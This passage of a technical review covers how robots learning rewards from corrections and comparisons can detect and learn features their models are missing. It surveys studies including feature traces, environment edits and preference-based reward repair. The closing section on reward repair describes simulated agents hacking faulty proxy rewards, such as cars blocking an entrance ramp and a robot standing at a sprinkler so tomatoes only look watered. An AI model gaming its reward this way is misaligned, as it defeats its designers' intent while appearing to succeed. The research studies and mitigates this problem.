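A richer hypothesis space makes detection harder. In the example with the middle route, neither list of weights gave a reason to pass close to both the laptop and the person. Suppose the robot also considers that the user might prefer small clearances, with weights of about (−0.71, −0.71). At β = 3, someone with these weights would choose the middle route 97% of the time. Adding this hypothesis therefore removes the flag, although the edge of the table is still missing from the model.

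In an expressive hypothesis space, some reward may fit almost any single demonstration, which Bobu and colleagues consider perhaps the biggest limitation of their approach. The robot needs many different examples to rule out every wrong reward, because each example may fit some reward even when no single reward fits them all. This is a particular problem for neural networks, which can fit many more inputs than a short list of features can. Their experiments used only a few features, so they don't show how quickly the signal weakens in larger models.

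### Separating missing information from bad decisions

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar ambiguity in medical records. Suppose doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records leave out blood pressure, a standard learner may conclude that B is better and that the doctors make the wrong decision 25% of the time. The data are equally consistent with the doctors being right every time and using information that the records don't contain.

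Benac and colleagues settle this by assumption: they trust the doctors. They then calculate how much information must be missing for the decisions to look nearly optimal. The method first learns one reward for all patients from the recorded data and freezes it. It then gives each patient's history n its own adjustment zₙ to that reward and looks for small adjustments that explain the remaining decisions. In its idealised form, the problem is to:

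minimise the sum of ‖zₙ‖, while keeping the mismatch between the actual decisions and an optimal policy below a set limit

The average size of the adjustments measures how much may be missing. Freezing the shared reward prevents the method from changing it to fit decisions that depended on missing information.

In simulated navigation tasks, the average sizes were 1.2 and 1.1 when one hidden fact determined the route, and 2.7 when there were two independent hidden facts. In a cancer simulator, the average size rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as Benac and colleagues hid more of the patient's state. With real intensive-care records, it was 5.6 when the learner had all the recorded variables and 13.7 when it had only the time. Giving the learner the time plus variables that predicted treatment poorly made almost no difference.

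The method also shows where the adjustments are needed. In the navigation tasks, they were concentrated where people in the same recorded position went different ways. Similarly, if a robot finds a person's behaviour hard to explain only near a certain object, a missing feature is more plausible than general clumsiness, although that part of the task might be difficult.

But the method doesn't resolve the ambiguity. It assumes the experts are nearly optimal, so it would count their real mistakes as missing information. Benac and colleagues used 500 trajectories for each simulated task, far more than a household robot would get from a few corrections. In the intensive-care result, nobody knows how much of the remaining 5.6 reflects information the doctors had and how much reflects inconsistent decisions.

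### What the flag leaves unknown

Even when a feature is missing, the robot can't identify it from low confidence alone. If the person demonstrates the middle route, the robot's belief is the same whether they were avoiding the edge of the table or protecting an open notebook. Low confidence does give the robot a reason not to trust its usual update. Bobu and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that a robot should ideally also identify the missing feature and add it to its model, but they noted that this is difficult because a single correction has so many possible explanations.

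The flag also depends on the person giving the robot input. If they watch the robot carry the mug too high and decide it isn't worth a push, the robot has no input to explain and its confidence doesn't change.

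## Whether answers to comparisons can reveal a missing feature

A robot that asks questions can look for signs of a missing feature in the answers, without waiting for someone to push it. Any answer might fail to fit its model, and two contradictory answers are an obvious warning sign. But the robot also picks the questions, so its choices determine which contradictions it can see.

### How a contradiction passes for noise

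In the three-route example, the robot can't distinguish route B, which passes close to the person, from route C, which doesn't. The person prefers A to B and C to A. If people never made mistakes, no reward in the robot's hypothesis space could explain both answers.

With β = 1, the robot expects mistakes. These are the probabilities of each answer under its two candidate laptop weights and under the person's true reward:

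| Answer | Laptop weight −0.5 | Laptop weight −2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A over B" | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| "C over A" | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The robot starts with a 50% belief in a laptop weight of −0.5. "A over B" raises this to 70%, and "C over A" lowers it to 54%. The robot ends up about where it began, as if two noisy answers had cancelled out. Bayes' rule only compares the two candidates with each other, so the robot's belief doesn't show that both predicted the pair of answers badly.

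### What a deliberate test would find

Because B and C have the same modelled features, any reward the robot can represent gives A the same probability p of being preferred to B as to C. The probability of "A over B" followed by "C over A" is therefore p(1 − p), which can't exceed 1/4 whatever the weights and β are. Under the true reward, the probability of this pair of answers is 0.70, about 2.8 times as high. If the person gives the pair three times, the evidence favours a richer model that contains the true reward over the robot's model by about 22 to 1. A robot that initially gave the richer model a 10% probability would now give it 71%.

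That calculation is optimistic. It assumes that the richer model already has the right weights, but a robot that doesn't know whether B or C is the problem has to split its probability between the two, which halves the ratio. The person would also give this exact pair of answers only 70% of the time. Accounting for the other possible answers, the ratio grows by a factor of about 1.8 per pair, so it takes about 11 questions to reach 20 to 1.

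Ordinary updating, meanwhile, leads the robot to the wrong weight for the laptop. The person picks A over B more reliably than C over A, so the modelled reward that fits best slightly favours A, which means a laptop weight of −0.5. After six pairs of questions, the robot will typically be about 95% confident in this wrong weight, even though the same answers could have revealed the missing feature.

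### Why a regret-based robot may never see the conflict

A robot using maximum regret asks "A or B?" or "A or C?" depending on how its planner breaks the tie between B and C. If the planner always picks B, the robot only asks "A or B?", and the person nearly always answers A. After three such answers, the robot's belief in the wrong weight is 93% and the score of asking again has dropped from 0.375 to about 0.10. The robot soon stops asking, without having seen a contradiction.

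If the planner's choice varies, the robot may collect contradictory answers by chance, but it treats them as a sign that it is still unsure about the laptop. After one contradictory pair, the score is back at 0.37, so the robot keeps asking about A. The question "B or C?" would expose the problem fastest, but it still scores zero, so the robot never asks it.

De Boi and Van Soom (2026), in *What Can a Gaussian Process Design Test?*, analyse this kind of blind spot for models that predict a measured quantity. They look for consistency relations, equations that a model's noiseless predictions must satisfy at the chosen measurement points. A straight-line model, for example, requires the value at a midpoint to be the average of the values at the two ends. If all 40 measurements are at the ends, no relation involves curvature, so a test based on these relations rejects the straight line 5% of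 the time, its false-alarm rate, however curved the truth is. Moving four of the measurements to the centre raises the rejection rate to 68% for a curvature of 2.5 times the noise. But keeping all the measurements at the ends is best for estimating the line.

The same algebra applies to comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing one trajectory over another are β times w·(φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)), which is linear in the difference in features. A robot with four features and unrestricted weights can therefore match any log-odds on four comparisons whose feature differences are linearly independent, so the answers can conflict with the model only once there is a fifth. The exception is a pair that matches on every modelled feature. The model predicts log-odds of zero for that pair, so it can conflict with the model on its own. The detection rates of De Boi and Van Soom are only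 an analogy here, because a precise measurement carries much more information than a choice between two options.

### Checking answers the robot already has

A posterior predictive check needs no extra questions. The robot draws weights from its current belief, simulates answers to the questions it has already asked, and checks whether the person's real answers look like the simulated ones.

Whether a check detects the missing feature depends on how the robot groups the answers. Suppose the robot has received the contradictory pair of answers three times. The person has then picked A in three of six comparisons, which is ordinary under the robot's model, so a check on the total would pass. Checking the two questions separately would show that A always beat B and never beat C, a pattern that simulated people produce only about 1% of the time. To check them separately, the robot has to store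 the trajectories it showed and not just their feature totals, which are the same for B and C.

*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a test of whether a set of comparisons fits the Bradley-Terry model when every option can have its own score. This test wouldn't detect the missing feature in the example, because scores of −3, −6 and −2 for the three routes explain the person's answers perfectly, even though the robot can't produce those scores from its features. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) comes closer to detecting a missing feature. It fits models to simulated comparisons with and without one of the variables that generated them, and proposes a measure of which model fits the rankings better. But this requires someone to have identified and measured the missing variable.

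Estimating the noise from the same answers can also hide a missing feature. In a simulation by De Boi and Van Soom, three shifted measurements out of 40 raised the estimated noise variance to almost four times its true value, which makes a test less likely to reject the model. Similarly, a robot that estimates β can lower it to zero, which gives every contradictory pair the maximum probability of 1/4. A low β is a warning, as it was for corrections, but a check that uses it as the person's normal noise level will be too lenient.

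Current systems make little use of answers in this way, even for features they already have. Before the questions begin, Merker and colleagues diagnose which features were learned poorly from a person's demonstrations. They leave updating that diagnosis as answers arrive to future work.

### Repeated questions

Repeating a question gives the robot a separate estimate of the noise in a person's answers. Keswani and colleagues describe a study of kidney allocation in which participants answered 60 comparisons a day for ten days, with six comparisons repeated in every session. On some of the repeated comparisons, participants departed from their usual choice 10–18% of the time. Knowing this rate would help the robot estimate how many contradictions to expect.

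However, repeating "A or B?" alone will never reveal the missing feature. The person picks A 95% of the time, which a laptop weight of −0.5 explains perfectly if β is 6. De Boi and Van Soom likewise find that repeated measurements at one point test only the noise. The repeats become useful once the robot also repeats "A or C?", because it can then detect that two questions that are identical under its model get different answers.

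People may also remember their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are. But in the kidney study, many participants weighed the patients' features differently from one session to the next, so a contradiction between sessions may just mean that the person changed their mind.

### Pairs that match on every modelled feature

Asking "B or C?" is the most direct test. Each answer has a 50% chance under every modelled reward, but C has a 98% chance under the true reward. Because the modelled rewards all give the same odds, the answers won't change the robot's belief about the weights, so it has to keep a separate count of them to detect the missing feature.

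If the robot has no idea which route the person might prefer, it can't learn from the first answer whether a feature is missing. It has to repeat the question and see how consistent the answers are. Someone who picked at random would choose the same route six times in a row only 3% of the time. The robot should swap the order in which it shows the two routes, since an indifferent person might always pick the one shown first.

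Letting people answer "about equal" makes this test more efficient. With the settings that Bıyık and colleagues used, someone who cares about nothing the model leaves out would give that answer to a matched pair 46% of the time. A definite choice is therefore up to 1/0.54, or about 1.85, times as likely if a feature is missing. For five definite choices, the ratio rises to as much as 22. Each choice could come from a different pair, so the robot could test five ways of moving.

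A matched pair tests only what differs between its two paths. If the robot varies the height of the mug while the person cares about the noise of the motors, the robot may learn nothing. Pairs that differ in several unlisted ways cover more possibilities, but the effects of those differences can cancel out.

A robot can detect a missing feature much more reliably if it chooses questions to test for a specific one. De Boi and Van Soom simulated a search for a narrow bump in an otherwise smooth function. Their test detected the bump 48% of the time before they added an extra measurement. Placing that measurement where it would most improve detection raised the rate to 72%, compared with 51% for placing it where the model was most uncertain and 49% for placing it at random. But they had specified the bump's shape and position in advance.

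*Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) also proposes scoring experiments by how well they can detect a flaw in the model, and demonstrates this on models of a spring and an F-16 aircraft. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) considers several remedies for wrong models and calls them at best a partial solution, because they rely on someone being able to build a better model.

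### What each test costs in the example

The robot could also pick some of its questions at random. The table compares this with the other tests, using the average number of questions before a richer model with the true reward is ahead by 20 to 1:

| Questions | Average number needed |
|---|---|
| "A or B?" and "A or C?" equally often | About 11 |
| "A or B?" only | Never enough |
| "B or C?" only | About 5 |
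| "A or B?", with one question in five drawn at random from the three possible pairs | About 23, of which four or five are random |

These figures assume that repeated answers are independent and that the robot's own model uses whichever weights and β fit best. Not knowing whether the person will object to B or C adds about one question to the matched-pair test and two or three to the test that uses A. The predictive check requires no extra questions if the robot would have asked both anyway.

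The last row overstates how well random questions usually work. With only three pairs, two-thirds of the random questions expose the conflict. In a real room with thousands of possible paths, few random pairs would match closely on the modelled features, so the robot would need many more answers to separate the effect of a missing feature from the effects of the modelled ones. The robot also has to ask 23 questions, and a robot that stops when its estimated regret is low won't ask that many.

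### When chosen questions make a wrong model worse

Random questions have a second purpose, which is to keep the robot's data representative. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, prove a bound on how badly a wrong model can predict after training on unrepresentative data. Leaving out constants, it has this form:

prediction error ≤ C · (B² + sampling error − interaction)

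B is the largest gap between the truth and the best predictor the model can express. C is the largest ratio of how often a situation comes up in use to how often it comes up in training. If people are nearby in 10% of a robot's tasks but only 1% of its questions, C is at least 10. The interaction term arises because errors from limited data sometimes offset the model's built-in error and sometimes add to it. B and the interaction term are zero when the model is right, so enough data brings the bound to zero whatever C is. A wrong model leaves an error that more data can't remove, and C multiplies that error.

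The theorem applies to reward learning only by analogy. It covers squared error in predicting a number, with training data drawn independently from a fixed distribution, whereas a robot chooses each question based on earlier answers and is judged by regret. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on error, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how close real errors come to it.

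Guarantees for active learning can also fail when the model is wrong. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) proves a guarantee for a classifier, but it holds only if the misspecification is no larger than the error the user will accept. In the three-route example, the robot gives "C over B" a probability of 50% when the true probability is 98%, so a guarantee with this condition would be useless in practice.

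*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) reports the most relevant experiment, in which simulated people chose between a gamble and no change. When the learner had the right theory of how people make such choices, picking questions by information gain worked faster than picking them at random. But when the learner used classical expected-utility theory and the simulated people followed prospect theory, which describes real choices better, picking questions by information gain led to worse predictions than random picking over 100 questions. The learner knew every payoff and probability, so it had the wrong formula but no missing inputs. The experiment therefore shows that picking questions by information gain can worsen predictions in preference learning, but it doesn't measure this effect when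 a feature is missing.

Sloman and colleagues also found that assuming noisier answers reduced the harm. In a simpler task, fitting a line to curved data, a tenfold increase in the assumed noise almost eliminated the harm. The corresponding change for a robot is to lower β, but the robot then learns more slowly from every answer, including those it interprets correctly.

### Criteria designed for wrong models

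Several recent methods change how the system scores a question. Tang and colleagues multiply information gain by two factors, one favouring questions that make the data more representative and the other favouring places where the errors are likely to offset each other. Their method made the best predictions in all three of their experiments with wrong models, including one that fitted a straight line to a curve. But it chose the least representative data in two of the three, so representativeness can't be the main reason for its success there.

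Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replace the usual likelihood with a loss function that can give suspicious observations less influence, both when choosing a question and when learning from the answer. Their method often beat standard information gain when the data contained outliers or the noise model was wrong. It had low error in every scenario on one of their four tasks, which was to learn an agent's preferences from ten choices between pairs of baskets. They also tested the method of Tang and colleagues on a drug-dosing task, where it did much worse than the others under both kinds of wrong model. This suggests that a criterion that works well under one kind of error may fail under another.

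*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* reports that, compared with standard design and updating, its method reduced error by about 4% in a linear regression with unexpected outliers and by about a third in a test of two product versions with unexpectedly variable results. In the second task, much of the gain came from updating more cautiously. Random designs with the cautious update had an error of 0.090, compared with 0.106 for the best standard designs with the standard update.

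None of these criteria would make a robot ask "B or C?". Tang and colleagues multiply an information gain of zero by other factors, so it stays at zero. For choice questions, Barlas and colleagues raise the likelihood to a power, which leaves equal likelihoods equal. The maximin score also stays at zero. Cautious updating would slow the robot's drift towards the wrong laptop weight but wouldn't stop it.

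### Random questions as insurance

Sloman and colleagues suggest adding some exploratory trials to protect against a wrong model. How much the system loses by doing this depends on how much it gains from choosing its questions, and the evidence on that gain is mixed. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, three of the established methods did significantly better with chosen questions than with random ones. A fourth didn't, and the paper's own method did about equally well with either.

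For language models, using random comparisons to guard against a missing feature may sacrifice little performance. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons between their own answers, with other AI models as judges. Choosing pairs by uncertainty instead of at random barely increased how often the judges preferred the trained model, and each round took about 20 times as long. With one of the smaller models, however, some training runs on random pairs badly damaged its general abilities, and choosing pairs by uncertainty prevented this. The researchers tested only one selection method and did not deliberately leave anything out of the model.

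If a household robot can ask only ten questions, picking two at random uses up a fifth of them. It should at least draw those two from the tasks it will perform. In the experiments of Sloman and colleagues and of Tang and colleagues, "random" means drawn from the situations in which the model will be used, not from arbitrary movements that the robot would never make.

Random questions still can't give the robot a feature it lacks. With enough of them, a learner approaches the best reward its model can express, but in the three-route example that reward has the wrong laptop weight. Random questions help find a missing feature mainly because they may produce look-alike comparisons with different answers, which the robot will detect only if it checks for them.

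## Teaching the system a missing feature

A robot that has detected a missing feature still can't measure it. To account for the mug's height, it needs a function that turns its observations, such as the positions of its joints and nearby objects, into a number for height. A programmer could write this function, but most users couldn't. Feature Expansive Reward Learning, which Bobu and colleagues developed, lets people teach the function by moving the robot's arm. Other methods learn the missing part of the reward from comparisons, without asking anyone what it is.

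### From an unexplained push to a new feature

The method builds on the confidence estimate β̂, which is low when none of the robot's modelled features explains a push. It has five steps:

1. The person pushes the arm, and the robot calculates β̂. If β̂ is above a threshold ε, the robot updates its weights as usual.
2. If β̂ is below ε, the robot asks the person for several feature traces. A feature trace is a sequence of states along which the missing feature steadily decreases.
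3. The robot trains a small neural network on the traces. The network's output is the new feature.
4. The robot adds this feature to its list with a weight of zero.
5. The robot goes back to the original push, uses it to update the weights on the longer list, and replans its path.

To teach height, the person holds the arm high above the table and lowers it to the surface. To teach closeness to a laptop, they start with the robot's hand above the laptop and move it away until they are comfortable with the distance. To teach the robot to keep a cup upright, they start with the cup upside down and turn it the right way up. The person could instead give each state a number, but *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* points out that the robot would need a great many numbers.

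The fifth step changes the robot's behaviour. In the mug example, suppose the new height feature totals 6 along the planned path and 4 along the path implied by the push. With a step size of 0.5, the weight on height becomes 0 + 0.5 × (4 − 6) = −1, so the robot now prefers low paths. Bobu and colleagues update only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, because earlier research found that people can correct one feature at a time more easily than several at once. Straight after feature learning, this is the new feature, so the robot ignores any slight movement of the mug towards the person caused by the same push.

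Bobu and colleagues tested the method with corrections and demonstrations, but a robot that asks questions could use the new feature too. It would first have to assign probability to a range of weights for height, because if it were certain the weight was zero, it would still learn nothing from asking "high or low?"

### Learning from the order of states

The network φ takes a state s and returns the value of the new feature. Training uses the same kind of formula as the Bradley-Terry model, applied to single states and one feature instead of whole trajectories and their rewards:

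P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

The first loss rewards the network for putting the states of each trace in the right order:

L_order = −(sum of log P(s above s′) over all pairs in which s comes before s′ in the same trace)

This leaves open how different traces compare. Two traces might both start above the laptop and move away in different directions. The network could order each one correctly while giving the first values from 1 down to 0.5 and the second values from 0.5 down to 0. A second loss therefore encourages all the traces to start at the same value and to end at the same value:

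L_equal = −(sum of log P(s above s′) + log P(s′ above s) over all pairs of starts and all pairs of ends)

Each term in this sum is smallest when the two states have equal values, which makes P equal to 1/2. The total loss is L_order + λL_equal, where λ sets the weight of L_equal relative to L_order.

A short trace produces many training pairs. In the robot experiments of *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, the average trace had 31 states, which gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs. Ten such traces give 4,650 ordered pairs, but only 45 pairs of starts and 45 pairs of ends. Because of this imbalance, training could settle on a solution in which the starts don't match each other or the ends don't match each other. To prevent this, Bobu and colleagues repeated each pair of starts and each pair of ends five times and multiplied the loss on those pairs by ten.

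The 465 pairs give much less information than 465 separate answers would, since the 30 pairs of neighbouring states already determine the order within all the others. Repeating the same trace ten times teaches the robot no more than giving it once. A good teacher varies the starting height and the direction of movement so the traces cover more of the space.

The second loss assumes that every trace runs from the feature's highest value to its lowest. If that isn't possible, the person can give the start and end values as percentages of the feature's range.

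### How accurate the learned features were

Someone familiar with the algorithm taught a real robot arm six features. Two were height above the table and the angle of a cup. The other four were closeness to a laptop, to a laptop that the researchers later moved, to a person (with a wider margin in front than at the sides), and to two objects or the gap between them. Bobu and colleagues then compared each learned feature with the true one in 10,000 states, many of them far from any trace.

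The errors were much smaller than those of an untrained network, and for most features they fell with more traces. Four traces were enough for height and for closeness to the laptop. With ten traces, the network learned only the rough shape of the feature that involved two objects.

Redundant inputs caused much of the difficulty. A full description of the arm and the objects takes 97 numbers, many of which change together, so a network trained on few traces can easily learn an accidental pattern. Bobu and colleagues reduced the list to 27 numbers for positions and nine for the orientation of the hand. Using all 36 still made two of the features considerably less accurate, so in the main experiments they gave the network either positions or orientation. When they gave it only the nine numbers needed for the feature with two objects, it learned the fine detail as well.

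Someone therefore has to know which inputs the missing feature depends on. Bobu and colleagues also tried choosing the inputs automatically. They trained one network on positions and another on orientation, using half of the traces, and kept whichever did better on the other half. This method picked the right inputs about 85% of the time, but the learned feature was worse when it picked the wrong ones.

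### Traces compared with demonstrations

The robot could instead ask the person to demonstrate the whole task. Deep inverse reinforcement learning trains a network to infer a reward from such demonstrations, using raw observations instead of a list of features. Bobu and colleagues compared the two approaches on three tasks with the real arm. In each task, the robot knew one feature that mattered and one that didn't, and lacked a third that mattered as much as the first. They also gave the deep learner the known features, and its demonstrations contained more states than the traces did.

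Feature Expansive Reward Learning came closer to the true reward than deep learning from the same number of demonstrations, whether the robot had one trace or ten. Its error fell steadily with more traces, while the deep learner's error showed no such trend. The paths planned with Feature Expansive Reward Learning between 100 random pairs of start and end points also earned more true reward (p = 0.0001).

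One likely reason is that a demonstration combines all the features into one path that is good overall, so the learner has to work out both what the features are and how the person trades them off. A trace isolates one feature and also covers states that a good demonstration would avoid, such as those directly above the laptop.

In these experiments, the researchers knew which feature was missing and taught exactly that one. The results therefore show how well the robot learns once it has asked for traces, but not how often a low β̂ would lead it to ask at the right time.

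### What novices could teach

In a user study, twelve people with technical backgrounds used a mouse to drag a simulated arm instead of moving a real one, because of the COVID-19 pandemic. After practising on one feature, they gave ten traces for each of three others. The features learned from their traces were far more accurate than an untrained network and not significantly worse than those learned from experts' traces (p = 0.096), although with so few participants the study could have missed a real difference. Several participants said they knew which traces they wanted to give but found them hard to produce with a mouse.

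Whether these features improved the reward depended on how many of them the robot had to combine. When only one feature was missing, learning with the novices' feature produced a better reward than deep learning from expert demonstrations on the real arm (p < 0.0001). The novices taught only the feature, and an expert supplied the corrections that set its weight.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* also tested a harder case, in which the robot started with no features and learned up to three. When experts taught the features, the robot learned a more accurate reward than the deep learner, except that the deep learner eventually did well when the reward depended only on height. The robot had no significant advantage when novices taught the features. This comparison favored the deep learner, which again had expert demonstrations from the real arm, but the result still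 suggests that a robot shouldn't automatically keep every feature it learns.

The paper proposes two ways to check a newly learned feature. The robot could recalculate its confidence, β̂, with the new feature included. If β̂ is still low, the feature probably isn't what the person had in mind. Or the robot could show the person what it has learned and let them decide. In the user study, participants who taught all three features better than average were more certain that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results (p = 0.001). So a person's own judgement may be a useful guide, although nobody has tested either check.

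A more serious gap is that Bobu and colleagues told participants which features to teach and showed them pictures of each one. The researchers assume that a person who has just pushed the robot knows what they were trying to change. That seems reasonable for the height of a mug, but someone who pushed the arm because its movement made them uncomfortable might not know how to show discomfort steadily decreasing. Bobu and colleagues say that comfort may be too abstract to teach this way, and they expect features that change abruptly, such as a strict limit, to be cumbersome to teach.

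### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Even a clear trace can be ambiguous. When someone drags the arm away from a laptop, they may also move it away from the edge of the table, lengthen its path and change its posture. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) propose that the person move the objects instead of the arm. The robot replays the same movement while the person rearranges the scene until the movement is acceptable. Because the movement stays the same, only the rearrangement can explain why the new scene is better.

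Suppose the robot's hand is directly above a laptop, and a cup stands 10 cm to the laptop's right. The person wants the robot to avoid the laptop and doesn't care about the cup. They can move either the arm or the laptop 30 cm to the left, with these effects on the distances in centimetres:

| Change | Hand to laptop | Hand to cup | Laptop to cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm moves left | 0 → 30 | 10 → 40 | 10 → 10 |
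| The laptop moves left | 0 → 30 | 10 → 10 | 10 → 40 |

If the person moves the arm, the robot can't tell whether they are protecting the laptop or the cup, because the hand moves away from both. If they move the laptop, the distance from the hand to the cup stays the same, which rules out the cup, but the person might want the laptop and the cup farther apart. Only the distance from the hand to the laptop increases in both cases, so the two kinds of trace together identify it as the missing feature.

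Ngui and colleagues tested this with a cup next to a laptop. They used a training loss like that of Feature Expansive Reward Learning and compared its original network with several new ones. When they moved the arm, all the networks learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had originally stood, and none linked the feature to the laptop. When they moved the laptop instead, one network learned a feature close to the true one.

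That network, the Relational model, describes each object by its type, its properties and its position relative to the robot's hand. For this model, moving an object to the left is the same as moving the hand to the right, so it can learn from both kinds of trace. The original network still failed to connect the feature to the laptop. Two graph networks, which infer the relations between objects, learned to avoid too wide an area.

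The Relational model represents each object only in relation to the hand. It therefore can't wrongly infer that the person wants the laptop and the cup farther apart, but it also couldn't learn that preference if someone had it. The graph networks can represent relations between objects, although none of the experiments tested such a preference.

Ngui and colleagues generated all the traces themselves and leave a user study to future work. They used an extended-reality system, in which people can move or change virtual objects freely. In a real kitchen, someone would have to move the laptop while the robot repeated a movement they disliked. Nobody yet knows whether people would think to do this, or which objects they would move.

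### Features that matter only in some situations

A person may want the robot to avoid the laptop only when the robot is carrying an open cup. To teach this, Ngui and colleagues trained the networks on ordinary traces with an open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed one, along which the feature should stay constant. The original network learned the same feature for both cups because it had no input for whether the cup was open. The graph networks had almost no error on the closed-cup traces, so they had learned that the laptop didn't matter when the cup was closed.

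*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) teaches such conditions with questions instead of traces. The robot already has a feature, such as distance to the stove, and learns how the rest of the situation should change that feature's value. It shows the person two situations and asks in which one the robot better respects the distance to the stove. If the stove is off in both, the person can call them equal, however close the robot is in each.

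With simulated users, the method needed about a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy, not counting an earlier stage in which every method received 100 or 300 other questions. Twelve people also used it to teach their own preferences, and they rated every trained version significantly higher than the original feature. Six of them broadly agreed on how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person. The other six had five different views, so a designer could hardly have written one rule for everyone.

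The method adjusts only features already on the list. It could teach the robot that the mug's height matters more when the mug is full, but only if the robot could already measure height.

### Learning an extra feature from comparisons

Traces and edits both require a person who knows what is missing. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, ask only for ordinary comparisons. Their simulated self-driving car has four hand-written features, which cover staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. They add a fifth feature, a neural network φₙ with its own weight:

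reward = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄ + wₙφₙ

Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 comparisons that the system chose for them, then 75 standard ones that Katz and colleagues kept for testing. Training used 70 of the first 100 answers to adjust both the network and the weights so that the reward predicted the driver's choices. Katz and colleagues used the other 30 to pick the best five of 40 training runs.

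The extra feature made predictions on the test questions more accurate for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the four original features already predicted best. The learned driving also varied more between drivers. With only the original features, the best trajectories were almost identical for nearly all of them.

Katz and colleagues chose their questions using only the four original features and trained the network afterwards. The network could therefore learn what those features missed only from differences that happened to appear in the questions.

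The network also may not have found many new considerations. Its inputs were the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance to the other car, which are nearly the same quantities the original features use. For one driver, the network rewarded driving straight and staying on the road, away from the other car. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from a better formula for things the model already included.

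For the same driver, one input really was missing. The network received the distance to the other car but not whether that car was in front or behind, so it valued both positions equally. Katz and colleagues then added an input that showed whether the gap between the cars was growing or shrinking. With this input, the network learned that the driver preferred to be ahead of the other car. The 100 comparisons already contained evidence of this preference, but the first network could not represent it.

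### Repairing a faulty reward

A designer may already have a complete reward function that works badly because it leaves something out. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's reward, called the proxy, and learn a correction g for each step from state s to state s′ by action a:

repaired reward(s, a, s′) = proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

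The method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, works in rounds. The system trains a policy on the current reward and records some of its trajectories. It also records trajectories from a reference policy, such as one that imitates past human decisions. A person compares trajectories from the two policies, and the system uses the answers to update g.

This way of choosing questions doesn't depend on what the system is uncertain about. In the mug example, if the robot carries the mug high and the reference policy carries it low, the person will see both, even though the comparison would score zero for information or regret. The method also focuses on the behaviour the faulty reward produces, where the reward's errors do the most harm.

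The person's answers don't fully determine how to correct the reward. In the three-route example, suppose the robot already has the right laptop weight, −2, so its proxy reward is −3 for A and −2 for both B and C. The robot takes B and the reference policy takes A. The person prefers A because B passes too close to them. The correction could raise A above −2 or lower B below −3. Raising A also puts it above C, so the robot takes A, which has a true reward of −3. If the correction lowers B instead, the robot takes C, the best route, with a true reward of −2.

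Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore train g with three terms:

loss = preference loss + λ₁ · (average of g(ξ₁)² + g(ξ₂)² over pairs the proxy ranks correctly) + λ₂ · (average of g(preferred trajectory)² over pairs it ranks wrongly)

The first term makes the repaired reward agree with the person's answers. The second discourages changes where the proxy was already right. The third discourages changing the reward of the trajectory the person preferred, so the system tends to lower the reward of the rejected one instead. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as answers accumulate, which lets the system move away from these assumptions if they are wrong.

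The correction can single out B only if the network's inputs show where the person is. If they don't, B and C look the same, the correction lowers both, and the robot takes A, as it did when it attributed the person's answer to the laptop.

### How well the repairs worked

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems, each with a proxy that leads to bad behaviour:

- For pandemic restrictions, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, so the policy keeps strict lockdowns even when infections are low.
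- For insulin doses, it favours low treatment costs at the expense of the patient's health.
- For motorway traffic, it rewards average speed, so the self-driving cars block the entrance ramp to keep other cars off the road.
- For watering tomatoes in a small grid, it also rewards standing at a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes merely look watered.

After two updates, the repaired reward led to better behaviour than every alternative on three of the problems and tied with the best alternative on traffic. By the end, it matched or beat all of them on every problem. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and other ways of repairing the proxy. The final policies also did better than the reference policies.

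One rival method learns a similar correction but compares only trajectories from the robot's own current policy. In the tomato task, this policy takes the robot straight to the sprinkler. The robot learned from the comparisons to value the tomatoes along the way, but it never explored the rest of the grid. The new method avoided this problem because its reference policy behaved differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried replacing the reference policy with a randomly initialised one, and performance changed little. They conclude that the reference policy doesn't need to be good, as long as it covers situations that the robot's own policy doesn't.

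With the reference policy but without the last two terms of the loss, the method was less stable and did worse on all four problems. In the tomato task, it learned to overvalue whatever the reference policy did, which is equivalent to raising A in the three-route example.

The main practical obstacle is the number of comparisons. Each round used 361 comparisons for the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. Two updates of the pandemic reward took 12,482 comparisons, each between two sequences of up to 192 decisions. The answers came from the true reward function, with some random noise, and not from people, so the experiments show that the repair can work but not that people could supply the data.

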